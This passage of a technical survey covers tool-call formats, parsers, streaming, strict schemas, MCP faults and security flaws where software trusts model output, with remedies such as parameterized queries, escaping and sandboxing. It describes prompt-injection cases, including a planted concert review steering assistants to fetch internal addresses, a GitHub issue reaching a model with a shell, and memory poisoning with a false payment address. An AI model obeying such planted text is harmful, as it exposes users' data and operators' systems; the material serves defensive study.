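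Scripts had a clear advantage for very long lists of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote up to 70 JSON calls in one reply without omitting any, but left some out in a quarter of the tests with 72 calls and in every test with 100. With a script, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in either format, so the limit doesn't come from JSON itself.

The benchmark's functions only returned their own arguments, so the study measured whether models wrote the right calls, not whether an agent finished a job. This matters most for chains, where one call needs the result of another. In one example, the model's script called a function for the circumference of a circle, but calculated the circumference itself for the next call instead of using the returned value. It couldn't have calculated the result of a real order lookup this way. Patel and colleagues cite better evidence for chains from CodeAct, a 2024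 study in which code actions raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20 percent and needed 30 percent fewer rounds.

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, went in the other direction and removed the programming notation. Their models wrote a short piece of reasoning, then listed every tool with a yes or no:

```
Thinking: The customer asks about an earlier purchase.
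Website Information - NO
Talk to a Human - NO
Past Purchases - YES
Assessment finished.
```

Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the share of replies that selected exactly the right tools rose from 69.1 percent with the providers' own tool calling to 87.5 percent with this method. The gain was largest for Kimi K2, from about 40 to 90 percent, and smallest for GPT-5, from 85.9 to 92.2 percent. None of the tools took arguments, and each trial had only one message. Besides changing the notation, the method gave tool selection its own model call, prompted for reasoning first and made the model go through every tool by name, and any of these changes could have produced much of the gain. The shop could use a list like this to decide whether to open the refund tool, but another step would have to supply the order number and the amount.

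Kutschka and Geiger tested whether agents could save tokens with TOON and TRON, two compact replacements for JSON. They ran five configurations of open models on four benchmarks. When only the tool descriptions and results used the compact notation, TRON saved up to 27 percent of tokens and TOON up to 18 percent. Depending on the model, average accuracy with TRON ranged from 3 points above JSON to 14 below, and with TOON it was 1 to 9 points lower than with JSON. When the models also had to write their calls in the compact notation, the savings often disappeared. Qwen3-32B used 8 to 11 percent more tokens than with JSON in three of its four combinations of notation and reasoning mode, because each call the parser couldn't read led to another round of reasoning.

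In all three studies, the effect of a format varied greatly between models, and the failures are consistent with too little practice in that format during training. Developers considering switching formats should therefore test the exact model they plan to use.

### From the model to the payment

After a model writes a tool call, such as one to refund 50 dollars, the call passes through several programs before it takes effect. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) describes this path.

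The model produces the call in its own format. The inference server's parser separates it from the reasoning and the visible answer, and turns it into an object in the provider's standard form. In OpenAI's widely copied form, it looks roughly like this:

```
{"id": "call_7",
 "type": "function",
 "function": {
   "name": "pay_back",
   "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"1182\", \"amount\": 50}"}}
```

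Some providers return a tool call's arguments as a JSON document inside a string, with backslashes before its quotation marks. The program that receives the response has to parse it and then parse the string separately. Other providers return the arguments as an object, which needs no second parsing.

If the shop uses models from several providers, a gateway may translate the call from one provider's format to another's by reading the arguments and writing them out again. The client library in the shop's program then parses the reply. The agent framework finds the function named `pay_back` and often checks the arguments against the function's schema. In some systems, a guard, which can be a component or a person, approves or refuses each call. The executor then converts the arguments into the data types of its programming language and makes the payment. The result returns with the identifier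 "call_7" so the agent can match it to the request.

The programs that write and read tool calls may come from different teams, and a mismatch between them can require extra code. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes a system for engineering simulations whose developers wanted to switch between models. Qwen 2.5-Coder put its calls in the text of the reply, while LangChain, the framework they used, looked for calls in a separate field. The developers wrote a parser that first tries to read the whole text as JSON, then looks inside code fences, then takes the first passage in braces, and finally tries to repair JSON that stops too early. A newer Qwen model sometimes encoded its arguments twice, which put a string inside another string, so every tool also needed a helper function to unwrap them.

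These repairs allowed the same tools to work with several models, but they also make it easier to mistake a mention of a call for a real one. A parser that accepts the first passage in braces, for example, can treat an example in an explanation as a call. A framework that rejected calls in unexpected positions would have lost some genuine ones, but developers would have seen an error each time.

### A parser for each model family

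Models learn their call format during training, and their developers have not agreed on one. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, the documentation for the chipmaker's serving software, matches each family with its parser. These are some of the formats it lists:

| Model family | How it writes a call |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | JSON between two tags |
| Qwen3-Coder | Markup that names the function and then each argument |
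| Llama 4 | A Python-style list of function calls |
| Gemma 4 | Its own grammar, with special marks around strings |
| Phi-4 | A fixed word followed by a JSON list |
| gpt-oss | Separate channels for different kinds of output |

Formats also change within a model family. The same documentation lists four parsers for successive DeepSeek versions, from V3 to V4, and vLLM offers three for IBM's Granite models. If an operator selects the wrong parser, the server may find no calls and return the markup as an ordinary answer without reporting an error.

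A server could instead prompt every model to use the same format, but the models would then not be using the format they were trained on. It could also use a single parser that accepts many formats. vLLM's parser for the xLAM models comes close, since it accepts plain JSON lists, code fences and several kinds of tags. This is useful when models in the same family use different formats, but each added format makes the parser more likely to mistake a quoted example for a call. According to the vLLM documentation, developers have not agreed on which tokens should start and end a call. Llama 3.2 models produce no such tokens, so vLLM's parser for Python-style lists doesn't support replies that mix text with calls.

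The parser also has to fit the model's chat template, the rules that turn earlier messages, calls and results into a prompt. One Mistral template accepts only nine-digit call identifiers. vLLM generates longer ones, which caused an error until its developers supplied a modified template that keeps only the last nine digits. An agent with this fault could make its first call successfully and then fail when returning the result to the model.

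New models arrive so often that NVIDIA has developed a routine for writing their parsers. NVIDIA's *Build Tool-Calling Parsers in Rust with AI Agents* (November 2026) describes how an AI agent writes the code, while human-reviewed tests define what the code must do. Each test pairs a model's raw output with the exact sequence of reasoning, visible text and calls that the parser should return. The tests include damaged and unfinished calls, which the parser handles by following documented rules rather than trying to infer the intended call.

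### Calls that arrive in pieces

Providers often stream a reply in small chunks as the model generates it, so that a person can start reading immediately. The parser then has to handle each chunk before the rest arrives.

Suppose the marker that opens a call is 11 characters long, and a chunk ends with the first four. If the parser passes those characters on, part of the markup leaks into the customer's answer. If it holds back the entire chunk, ordinary text arrives late. A careful parser holds back only the ending that could still turn into a marker:

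```
buffer = buffer + chunk
held   = longest ending of buffer that could begin a marker
show(buffer without held)
buffer = held
```

After reading a complete opening marker, the parser stops showing text and collects the call until the closing marker arrives. NVIDIA points out that a marker can also occur inside an argument, so the parser has to track its position in the call and can't just search for the next marker.

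A stream can also end in the middle of a call. In NVIDIA's example, a call for the weather in Paris stops after "Par". While the stream is open, the parser has to wait, because the missing letters may be in the next chunk. If the stream ends there, the incomplete call should not run. For a complete, well-formed call to a tool that the application never offered, NVIDIA advises that the parser report the call unchanged and that the serving layer refuse it after checking the tool's availability, the permissions and the schema. If the parser replaced the unknown name with a similar one, the log would no longer show what the model had written.

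If a tool call is cut off partway through a number, a tolerant parser may accept the digits that arrived and complete the call, so a refund of 1,250 dollars could become 12. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that LangChain's parser for partial JSON does this, while strict parsers in Python and Go reject the same text. A partial parser is useful for showing progress, but the executor should receive arguments only after the stream has ended normally.

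Streaming can change a parser's result, even after the reply is complete. For one test reply, vLLM's parser for Python-style calls returned different values depending on whether it read the text whole or in pieces. Developers who test a parser only on finished replies would miss this, so tests should also split each reply at many points and compare the results.

### Strict tool use

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that applies constrained decoding to tool calls. When a developer adds `strict: true` to a tool's definition, the model can call only tools that exist, with arguments that match the schema. In Anthropic's example, a booking tool always receives the number of passengers as `2`, not `"two"` or `"2"`. The exceptions for refusals and replies that reach the length limit still apply.

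In vLLM, enforcement depends on how the application requests the call. vLLM always applies the mask if the application names a function or requires at least one call. If the model may choose between a call and an ordinary answer, vLLM constrains the arguments only when at least one tool is strict and the parser supports it. Otherwise the model's output is unconstrained, and the parser extracts whatever it can. Even for enforced calls, the documented guarantee is "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

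Requiring the model to call a tool avoids some parsing failures but means it can no longer choose to call none. If a customer only thanks the shop, the model would still have to call one of the shop's tools. The shop can provide a harmless tool for that case, just as it would add "none of these" to a list of labels.

The setting can also have no effect. According to an earlier edition of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server accepted the `strict` field so that existing programs would keep working, but ignored it. A developer who moved an agent from a commercial provider to that version would have lost the guarantee without seeing an error message. According to NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, the company's current server enforces the call format by default, but if the selected parser has no matching grammar, the server accepts the request and falls back to free generation.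 If the grammar can't represent part of a schema, the server may relax the rules for that part. An agent should therefore validate the arguments after generation, whatever the settings are.

### MCP and its new schemas

Many tools run on servers that the agent's developer didn't write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting to them. The agent's application contains an MCP client, which fetches the names, descriptions and schemas of each server's tools. To use a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments.

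The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the messages, but developers still make mistakes in the code around them. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 3,282 closed bug reports from 279 Python projects that provide MCP servers. Of these reports, 407 (about 12 percent) concerned MCP itself, and the researchers sorted them into five categories. Practitioners they surveyed confirmed that all five occur in practice. The study covers only faults in the servers' code, so it doesn't show how often a model or a client library causes a failure.

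Taraghi and colleagues recommend tests at the boundaries between components, checks on the form of responses, better diagnosis of configuration errors, and separate channels for logs. Separate log channels prevent another problem with in-band signalling. A local MCP server can send its messages through standard output, where programs also print by default. If a developer adds a debugging statement that prints "refund complete", that text appears among the protocol messages, and the client may fail to parse it.

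The MCP release of July 28, 2026, allows tools to use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema's 2020-12 version. Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* demonstrates the change with a bank transfer tool that needs an approval code for amounts above 10,000 dollars. Under earlier MCP versions, a rule like this often stood only in the tool's description, where a model could overlook it. A schema can now express it as a condition. For refunds above 200 dollars, the shop could write:

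```
"if":   {"required": ["amount"],
         "properties": {"amount": {"exclusiveMinimum": 200}}},
"then": {"required": ["approved_by"]}
```

Another keyword, `oneOf`, requires the arguments to match exactly one of several alternatives. The bank's tool uses it to separate internal transfers from international ones, so a call can't combine the account fields of one with the bank codes of the other. A gateway or the tool's server checks these rules before the tool runs. If a field is missing, the model gets an error identifying it and can correct the call. But the condition only ensures that "approved_by" has a value. A model that receives the error might make up a name, so the server still has to verify the approval. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the same warning about the code in its demonstration, which is visible in the schema.

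The new rules are harder to enforce during generation. For strict tools, NVIDIA's server rejects any schema that contains `oneOf`, `if` or `then`. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent schemas with `oneOf` to Gemini and to OpenAI's strict mode, and each rejected all 80 requests. A team that wants both protections can give the model a simpler strict schema, then check the finished call against the full schema on the server.

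### Two correct readings of one call

Two components can read the same arguments differently even if both work as documented. The JSON standard recommends, but doesn't require, that the names in an object be unique. If a name occurs twice, JavaScript keeps the last value, while other parsers keep the first or reject the document. Go's standard decoder also ignores case when it matches names to fields, unlike many other parsers.

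Programs also differ in how they handle numbers and types. JSON sets no limit on the size of an integer, but many programs store numbers in a floating-point format that can't represent every integer above $2^{53}$ (about 9 quadrillion), so the last digits of a very long order number may change. If a number arrives in quotation marks, one official MCP library converts it and another rejects the call.

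Frameworks can handle even ordinary input differently, because some fill in default values and others don't. Suppose the schema for `pay_back` has an optional field, `notify_customer`, that defaults to true, and the model leaves it out. A framework that fills in defaults passes true to the function. One that doesn't passes nothing, and the function may treat the missing value as false, so the customer gets the money but no message.

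To measure such differences, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical text to twelve parser configurations and five schema validators. Of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, 43 disagreed on at least one of 22 test inputs with repeated or disguised names. The researchers built those inputs to expose disagreements, and no pair disagreed on ordinary inputs. The figure therefore shows how often two libraries follow different rules, but is little guide to how often a non-adversarial call goes wrong. The two official MCP libraries disagreed on whether to accept 21 of 22 inputs with unusual types, but 20 of those inputs were extremely large integers, so the count mostly reflects a single difference.

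Their survey of real tools, which is more informative about everyday use, collected schemas from 106 MCP servers, including the 100 most-used servers in one public registry. Of 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9 percent) led to different arguments or different verdicts depending on which component processed them. In 17 cases, validators for different versions of JSON Schema disagreed on whether the schema itself was valid. In the other 541, the arguments depended on whether a component filled in defaults for omitted fields. Five of the six commercial models tested omitted an optional field in all 40 of their calls, although OpenAI's strict mode always produced complete calls. An omission is harmless if the tool itself applies the same default, but the survey of schemas couldn't establish whether the tools do this.

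If the component that approves a tool call parses it differently from the executor, the executor can run a different action from the one approved.

### Parsing a call once

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend parsing each call once and using the result for both approval and execution:

```
call = parse_once(complete_text)
call = keep_fields(call, approved_schema)
call = fill_defaults(call, approved_schema)

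if approved(call): run(call)
```

The first line also parses any JSON that an argument contains as text, so that no later component has to interpret it. The second removes fields that the approved schema doesn't list, because a JSON schema accepts extra fields unless it forbids them, and no schema in the survey did. The third line fills in the defaults before anyone approves the call. The executor then receives the same object that the guard checked, and the log records it too.

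If the executor runs on another machine, the call has to be sent as text and parsed again. The guard should then write out the approved object in a standard form that can be parsed in only one way, and add a cryptographic seal so that the executor can detect any change. In the tests, checking a parsed copy and forwarding the original text did no better than having no defence, because the executor still parsed the original itself. Validating the original text against a schema before forwarding it barely helped, for the same reason.

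The complete method blocked all 7,412 test inputs designed to defeat it and allowed all 1,120 ordinary calls the commercial models had written. The prototype doesn't yet handle `oneOf`, which MCP's new schemas allow, and it doesn't check types. It parses JSON inside a text argument only if the schema marks that argument as JSON, which none of the surveyed schemas did. Tool developers would have to add those marks before the shop could rely on the method for such arguments.

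Parsing once makes the approved and executed calls identical, but the approval can still be wrong. The shop's checks on the order's owner and the refund limit have to run on the parsed object, after the defaults are filled in and before the payment function receives it.

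## Security flaws where software trusts model output

Suppose the shop's agent answers questions about orders by writing a database query, which the program then runs. A customer sends a message that leads the model to write a query for everybody's orders instead of one person's. The query is well formed and every component works as documented, so the database returns the rows. The flaw is that the program treats the model's text as if one of the shop's developers had written it, which lets a stranger query the shop's database.

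In most published flaws of this type, someone influences the text a model receives, which changes the model's output, and software then uses that output without the checks it would apply to input from an untrusted user. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functions, because prompts can control the output.

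OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means depending too much on the output being accurate and appropriate. If a shop's model invents a 60-day return period and the staff honour it, they have relied on the model too much. If the model's reply contains a script and the shop's website runs it in a customer's browser, the website has handled the output improperly, even if the reply answered the customer's question correctly.

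Improper output handling ranked fifth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it fell to tenth in the August 2026 edition, while excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. The two risks overlap because a model that can use a shell or a payment function can do damage through either.

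### Flaws that need a model

Software built around language models also has many ordinary flaws. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, separated these from flaws that involve trusting model output. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components taken from the target list of Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Five security researchers traced how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation in each case, labelled the records independently and then settled their disagreements.

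Only 116 records concerned systems that use language models, and in only 41 did the attack have to pass through a model. The other 75 included flaws such as one in Open WebUI, a chat interface, where an ordinary request could write files to the wrong place. Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 by what the software did with the model's output:

| Class | What happens to the output | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
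| Generated code or expressions | The program runs it | 20 |
| Generated queries | A database runs it | 7 |
| Agent or tool actions | It selects a tool or supplies the arguments | 7 |
| Rendering | A browser or other interface displays it unsafely | 4 |
| Parsing or dispatch | A parser or handler processes it unsafely | 3 |

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2 percent) were rated critical. In 27 of the 41, the software ran generated text as code or as a query. This helps explain the high ratings, because an attacker who can run code on a server can usually do anything the application can.

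The total of 41 is a poor guide to how common these flaws are. The databases cover published open-source components, not private programs like the shop's, and the researchers left out cases with too little evidence. Rewards probably also draw attention to severe flaws, so critical ratings may be more common in this sample than among all such flaws.

### Model output that runs as code

Python's `exec` and `eval` functions run a string as code. Models were bad at arithmetic when LangChain was new, so an early version included a component called LLMMathChain, which had the model write Python code for a calculation and ran it with `exec`. A user could influence that code, and `exec` accepts anything Python can do, including reading files and starting other programs. The developers had assumed that a model asked for a calculation would write only a calculation. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry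 in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, where 9 and above is critical. The vulnerability database Safety lists LangChain 0.0.142 as the fixed version.

A few months later, the same component had another flaw with the same severity score. It now passed its expressions to numexpr, a library for fast numerical calculation. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr called `eval` on the text without properly sanitizing it. A developer who searched LangChain's own code for `eval` would not have found that call. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the first version without the flaw.

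Langroid, another framework for building applications on models, has had this problem for longer. One of its agents has a model write an expression over a table of data, then evaluates it with pandas, a Python library for such tables. Again the developers had trusted the model to write only harmless expressions. *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, published in the US National Vulnerability Database in May 2025, lists the flaw's severity as 8.1, or high. Version 0.53.15 filters the input by default against "the most common attack vectors", and the documentation now warns about the risk.

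Filters for this purpose have to anticipate everything a programming language allows. Langroid had added one to fix a closely related flaw in another agent, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) recorded a way around it in February 2026, with a severity score of 9.4. One of the filter's checks returned False for invalid input instead of raising an error, so the filter let that input through. Version 0.59.32 fixed this.

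In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) recorded another flaw in Langroid, with the maximum severity score of 10. When a developer switched on full evaluation, Langroid emptied one of the two lists of names available to the model's expression, to restrict what it could do. But Python automatically adds its built-in functions to the other list, and Langroid did not prevent this, so the expression could still call them. Version 0.65.2 fixes the flaw.

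Langroid's database agent had a similar weakness. It checked generated SQL partly by searching for the names of dangerous functions, but PostgreSQL accepts several spellings of the same function call. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54760*, some of these spellings passed the search and restored access to server files that an earlier fix should have blocked.

### Flaws in tool-call parsers

A parser for tool calls can introduce the same flaw before the application receives any output. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder looks up each argument's type in the tool's schema. If the schema gave no type that the parser recognized, it ran the argument through `eval`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-9141, which let a user run code on the inference server by getting the model to put that code into an argument.

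The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, which is high. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that it is not rated critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. The operator must also have enabled automatic tool calls and selected this parser. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

The server ran the code while parsing the tool call, so a refund limit or staff approval of each parsed call would have come too late to protect the shop. A safer parser would treat an argument of unknown type as text, or accept only plain values such as numbers and lists.

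Another vLLM parser could stall the server without running any code from the model. It recognizes Python-style tool calls with a regular expression that contains repetitions inside other repetitions. Such a pattern can match the same characters in many ways. If it can divide $n$ characters into groups however it likes, the number of possibilities is

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

For 30 characters, that is about 537 million possibilities, and a matching engine may try all of them before rejecting the text. The pattern was adequate for the calls its developers expected, but other text could keep the server busy until it slowed down or stopped responding to everyone. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) gives this flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 because it affects availability but exposes no data. The flaw was present from version 0.6.4 until version 0.9.0 fixed it in 2025.

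### A model with a shell in a public repository

Cline makes a programming assistant and keeps its source code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or make a request. On December 21, 2025, it added a workflow (a script that GitHub runs automatically) in which Claude read and sorted each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow and the model could run shell commands, which was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

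The developers had allowed the sorting workflow to read the code and write to issues, but not to change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly workflow that published new versions. Commands run in the sorting workflow could therefore affect the publishing workflow, which had access to the credentials for releasing software to Cline's users.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9. The company then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install the command-line version of Cline. On February 17, someone used the still-active token to publish an unauthorized version that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for.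 The unauthorized version stayed up for about eight hours.

Cline found no malicious code in the package and calls the impact low. Its account implies, but doesn't state, that the token leaked through the sorting workflow. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a grith.ai blog post that states this explicitly and puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

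Cline removed its AI sorting workflows and decided that future ones would be read-only and have no shell. Workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache, and Cline no longer uses a long-lived npm token. Staff also have to test that an old credential has stopped working instead of trusting a list of active ones. Only the first change concerns the model. The others limit what an attacker can reach after taking over a workflow, and would help just as much if the original flaw were an ordinary programming error.

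### Old web flaws reached through a model

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight well-known types of web flaw and finds that a model usually carries an attack to an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. It cites documented cases for five types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, template injection, command injection and missing checks on who owns a record. It constructs scenarios by analogy for the other three.

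They tested one of the constructed scenarios, in which an attacker gets a server to request an internal address that outsiders can't reach. Their test application, TicketOracle, has an assistant that answers questions about concerts. The assistant's only tool fetches the contents of any web address, and it runs on the same machine as an administrative interface that is closed to outsiders. An outsider who persuades the model to supply an internal address can therefore read user records or delete accounts.

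In April 2026 they tried four kinds of direct attack on seven models, ten times each. They also planted instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about that concert. For this indirect attack, the system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others:

| Model | Direct attacks, no restrictions in the prompt | Planted review, restrictions in the prompt |
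|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

The restrictions stopped all the direct attacks. With the planted review, they reduced successful attacks from 5 out of 10 to 0 for GPT-oss but increased them from 6 to 10 for Llama. The ten attempts ran one after another in the same conversation, so each figure is weaker evidence than ten separate trials would be. Opus's refusals, for instance, grew shorter as the conversation went on.

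Attacks on the same insecure application always succeeded with one model and never with another. A developer who tested it only with GPT-5.2 could have concluded that it was safe, and a later switch to a cheaper model would have exposed the flaw. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian used simple attacks and did not adapt them to the models that refused, so the failed attacks don't show that those models would withstand a determined attacker. They recommend two measures that don't depend on the choice of model. The application should build each address itself from a validated concert identifier, and network rules should block requests to internal addresses.

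### Following untrusted text through a program

Developers can search for such flaws with taint analysis, which marks data from outsiders as tainted, follows it through the program and reports any path that leads to a sink. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) summarizes earlier work of this kind and concludes that models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. One of the earlier tools, LLMSmith, found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, according to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian.

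In the support-desk program, the email is tainted, and so is the prompt that contains it. The tool can work out which inputs affect an ordinary function's result by reading its code, but it can't do this for `reply = model(prompt)`, because a model's behaviour comes from its weights. If the tool treats the reply as tainted whenever the prompt is, it finds the path from the email to `pay_back` but may also raise false alarms. It misses that path if it treats every reply as untainted.

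*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for repository workflows like Cline's. For each reusable component that calls a model, the tool records which inputs enter the prompt, which outputs come back, what the model can do and who may trigger it. It then looks for two kinds of path. In one, an outsider's text reaches an agent that can act directly. In the other, the text influences the agent's output, and a later script acts on that output. A workflow adapted from OpenAI's Codex repository has both kinds. In it, a model reads a new issue and returns a list of labels as JSON, and a script then applies them. An outsider who controls only the labels can do little harm, but the same structure could also be used to trigger a release.

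The tool reported 519 possible flaws among 13,392 workflows. Wang and colleagues confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496 of them, including 343 that nobody had reported before. They told maintainers about 187 and received 26 replies. In 24 of those cases, the maintainers accepted or fixed the problem. Most of the tool's reports were therefore right, but these figures don't measure how many flaws it missed. The researchers also found that only 21 of 1,033 components offered explicit control over who could trigger them. This slightly overstates the gap, because 301 of the components did not use a language model.

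In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to identify which parts of a prompt affected a given reply. They define an effect broadly, which matters for control flow. An email may lead the model to produce the word "refund" without containing it, but the email still determines the reply, so the reply should carry the email's taint.

Their method relies on attention, the mechanism through which a standard model moves information from one token's position to a later one. For a single unit of this mechanism, called an attention head, they prove a limit on how strongly a small change at position $s$ can affect the result at a later position $t$:

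$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_s} \right\rVert \le a_{ts}\, c_{ts}$$

Here $h_s$ is the head's input at the earlier position, $o_t$ is its output at the later one, $a_{ts}$ is how strongly $t$ attends to $s$, and $c_{ts}$ depends on the model's weights and the current text. If the attention is zero, a small change cannot pass through this head. But attention is rarely exactly zero, and a small value doesn't rule out a large effect because $c_{ts}$ may be large. A model can also attend to text that it doesn't use. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognize which attention patterns accompany real effects.

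Some earlier methods measured how much a small change in the input would alter the probability of the output. This measure contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the model produced. If an email leads the model to write "refund" with probability 0.999, the factor is 0.001, so the email seems to have almost no influence even though it determined the output.

In programs from 2,103 groups of related repositories, 12 to 14 percent of the values inserted into prompts had no effect on the reply. With a target of missing at most 1 percent of real effects, Sightline missed about 1 percent and removed 44 to 66 percent of the false ones, depending on the model. It needs one extra pass through the model, which takes at most 0.2 seconds. The error rate is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold, so it may not hold for an email designed to escape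 detection. In a test with an agent, a policy that used Sightline's labels blocked every attack call. The shop would still take less risk by treating every reply as tainted before a payment and using Sightline to sort out false alarms elsewhere.

Asking a language model to find the paths is less dependable. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), GPT-5.5 received the source code, the prompt and the model's output, and had to predict whether a value from the prompt would reach a dangerous sink. It found 39.1 percent of the real paths, and 69.4 percent of the paths it reported were real.

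### Remedies at the sink

Ma and colleagues gave their 116 flaws to five automated repair tools, each run with four models. A repair succeeded only if the program still built, blocked every test attack and passed every test of its normal functions. The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, because the purpose was to repair the software that receives the model's output.

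On average, the tools repaired 25.8 percent of the flaws that need a model, 10.8 percentage points below the rate for ordinary flaws in the same group of systems. The rate rose from about 10 percent with GPT-4o to 36 percent with GPT-5.2-Codex, so newer models may well do better. Among the larger classes, flaws that let software run generated code were the easiest to repair, perhaps because a call to `eval` is easy to locate. Fifteen of the 20 combinations of tool and model repaired no unsafe rendering flaws, although that class has only four.

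Of the 469 failed attempts that produced a patch, 219 kept the program working but left it open to at least one attack, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke a normal function. For example, in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, a model's SQL could use a database command that creates files on the server. A repair tool blocked dangerous words, including "attach", and so also rejected harmless queries that had the word in a column name. The developers instead used a feature of the SQLite database that blocks the operation itself, however the query is written.

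The other case is ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed HTML from the model with the built-in cleaning switched off. The repair tool's fix cleaned messages on their usual route, but messages already in display format took another route and skipped it. The developers turned cleaning back on at the last step before display, which every message passes through. In both cases the repair tool checked the text on its way to the code that uses it, while the developers put the check in that code, where it applies whatever route the text takes and however it is spelled.

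**Parameterized queries** carry over unchanged when the model supplies only values:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?"
run(query, [reply.order_id, session.customer])
```

The query takes the order number from the model and the customer's identity from the login. Checking that identity matters as much as using placeholders. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a public chatbot that disclosed other customers' addresses without any SQL injection, because it looked up any order number without checking who was asking.

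Placeholders do not help when the model writes the whole query, because the untrusted text is the command itself. For that case, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a check on the query's parsed structure. The shop could also give the agent a view of the database that contains only the current customer's orders. A query for everybody's orders would then return only that customer's orders.

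**Escaping** replaces special characters with harmless equivalents. On a web page, it replaces `<` with `&lt;`, so the browser displays a tag as text instead of interpreting it. The right replacement depends on the destination, since text that is safe in a paragraph may not be safe in a script or a file path. Escaping also removes formatting the model was meant to produce, such as bold type and tables. A program that needs formatting can use a sanitizer, which keeps only the tags on a short list of harmless ones. Links and images need their own rules, because an address can contain private data that the browser then sends to another party's server.

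**Avoiding evaluation** of model output as code is the most reliable remedy where the task is narrow. A calculator needs only numbers, brackets and a few operators. The program can parse those and compute the result itself, and anything else produces an error because the program has no code to handle it. Langroid's developers started from a full programming language and tried to filter out the dangerous parts, which leaves an opening whenever they forget one.

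**Sandboxing** is for tasks that need generated code, such as an open-ended analysis of sales figures. The code runs in a separate container or virtual machine, with limits on files, network access and time. Langroid's attempt to restrict `eval` was much weaker because the expression ran inside the application's own process. Even a separate machine can be unsafe if it shares resources with important systems. Cline's workflow ran in a temporary environment without permission to change the project's code, but it shared a cache with the publishing workflow. The sandbox's output is also untrusted, so a program that puts it on a web page still has to HTML-escape it.

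### Sinks without a standard remedy

All these remedies work because the sink has a syntax that distinguishes commands from values, or a boundary that another program can enforce. The shop's `pay_back` function has no such syntax. It receives an order number and an amount, so a fraudulent refund of 50 dollars looks exactly like a legitimate one. The shop's checks on the order and the amount still help, but escaping cannot reveal a false claim. The same problem arises when model output closes a ticket, chooses a tool or approves a release.

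Text shown to human readers is another such sink. Escaping the output prevents a script in it from running, but it does not remove false or misleading text, such as a request to pay an invoice into a different account.

A prompt for another model also lacks a placeholder for untrusted text, as does an agent's memory, which goes into later prompts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario in which a malicious web page uses a customer's logged-in browser to store a false payment address in an AI assistant's memory. Standard web protections can block the forged request. If the entry gets in some other way, such as through a summary of an email, the database stores it correctly as text, and nothing happens until the customer asks for the payment details weeks later. They recommend recording where each entry came from and asking the user to confirm important ones, though someone still has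 to judge whether the address is right.

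## What schema enforcement prevents and what it leaves open

No escaping or placeholder protects `pay_back`, so a developer may hope that a strict schema will. The case for that hope is short:

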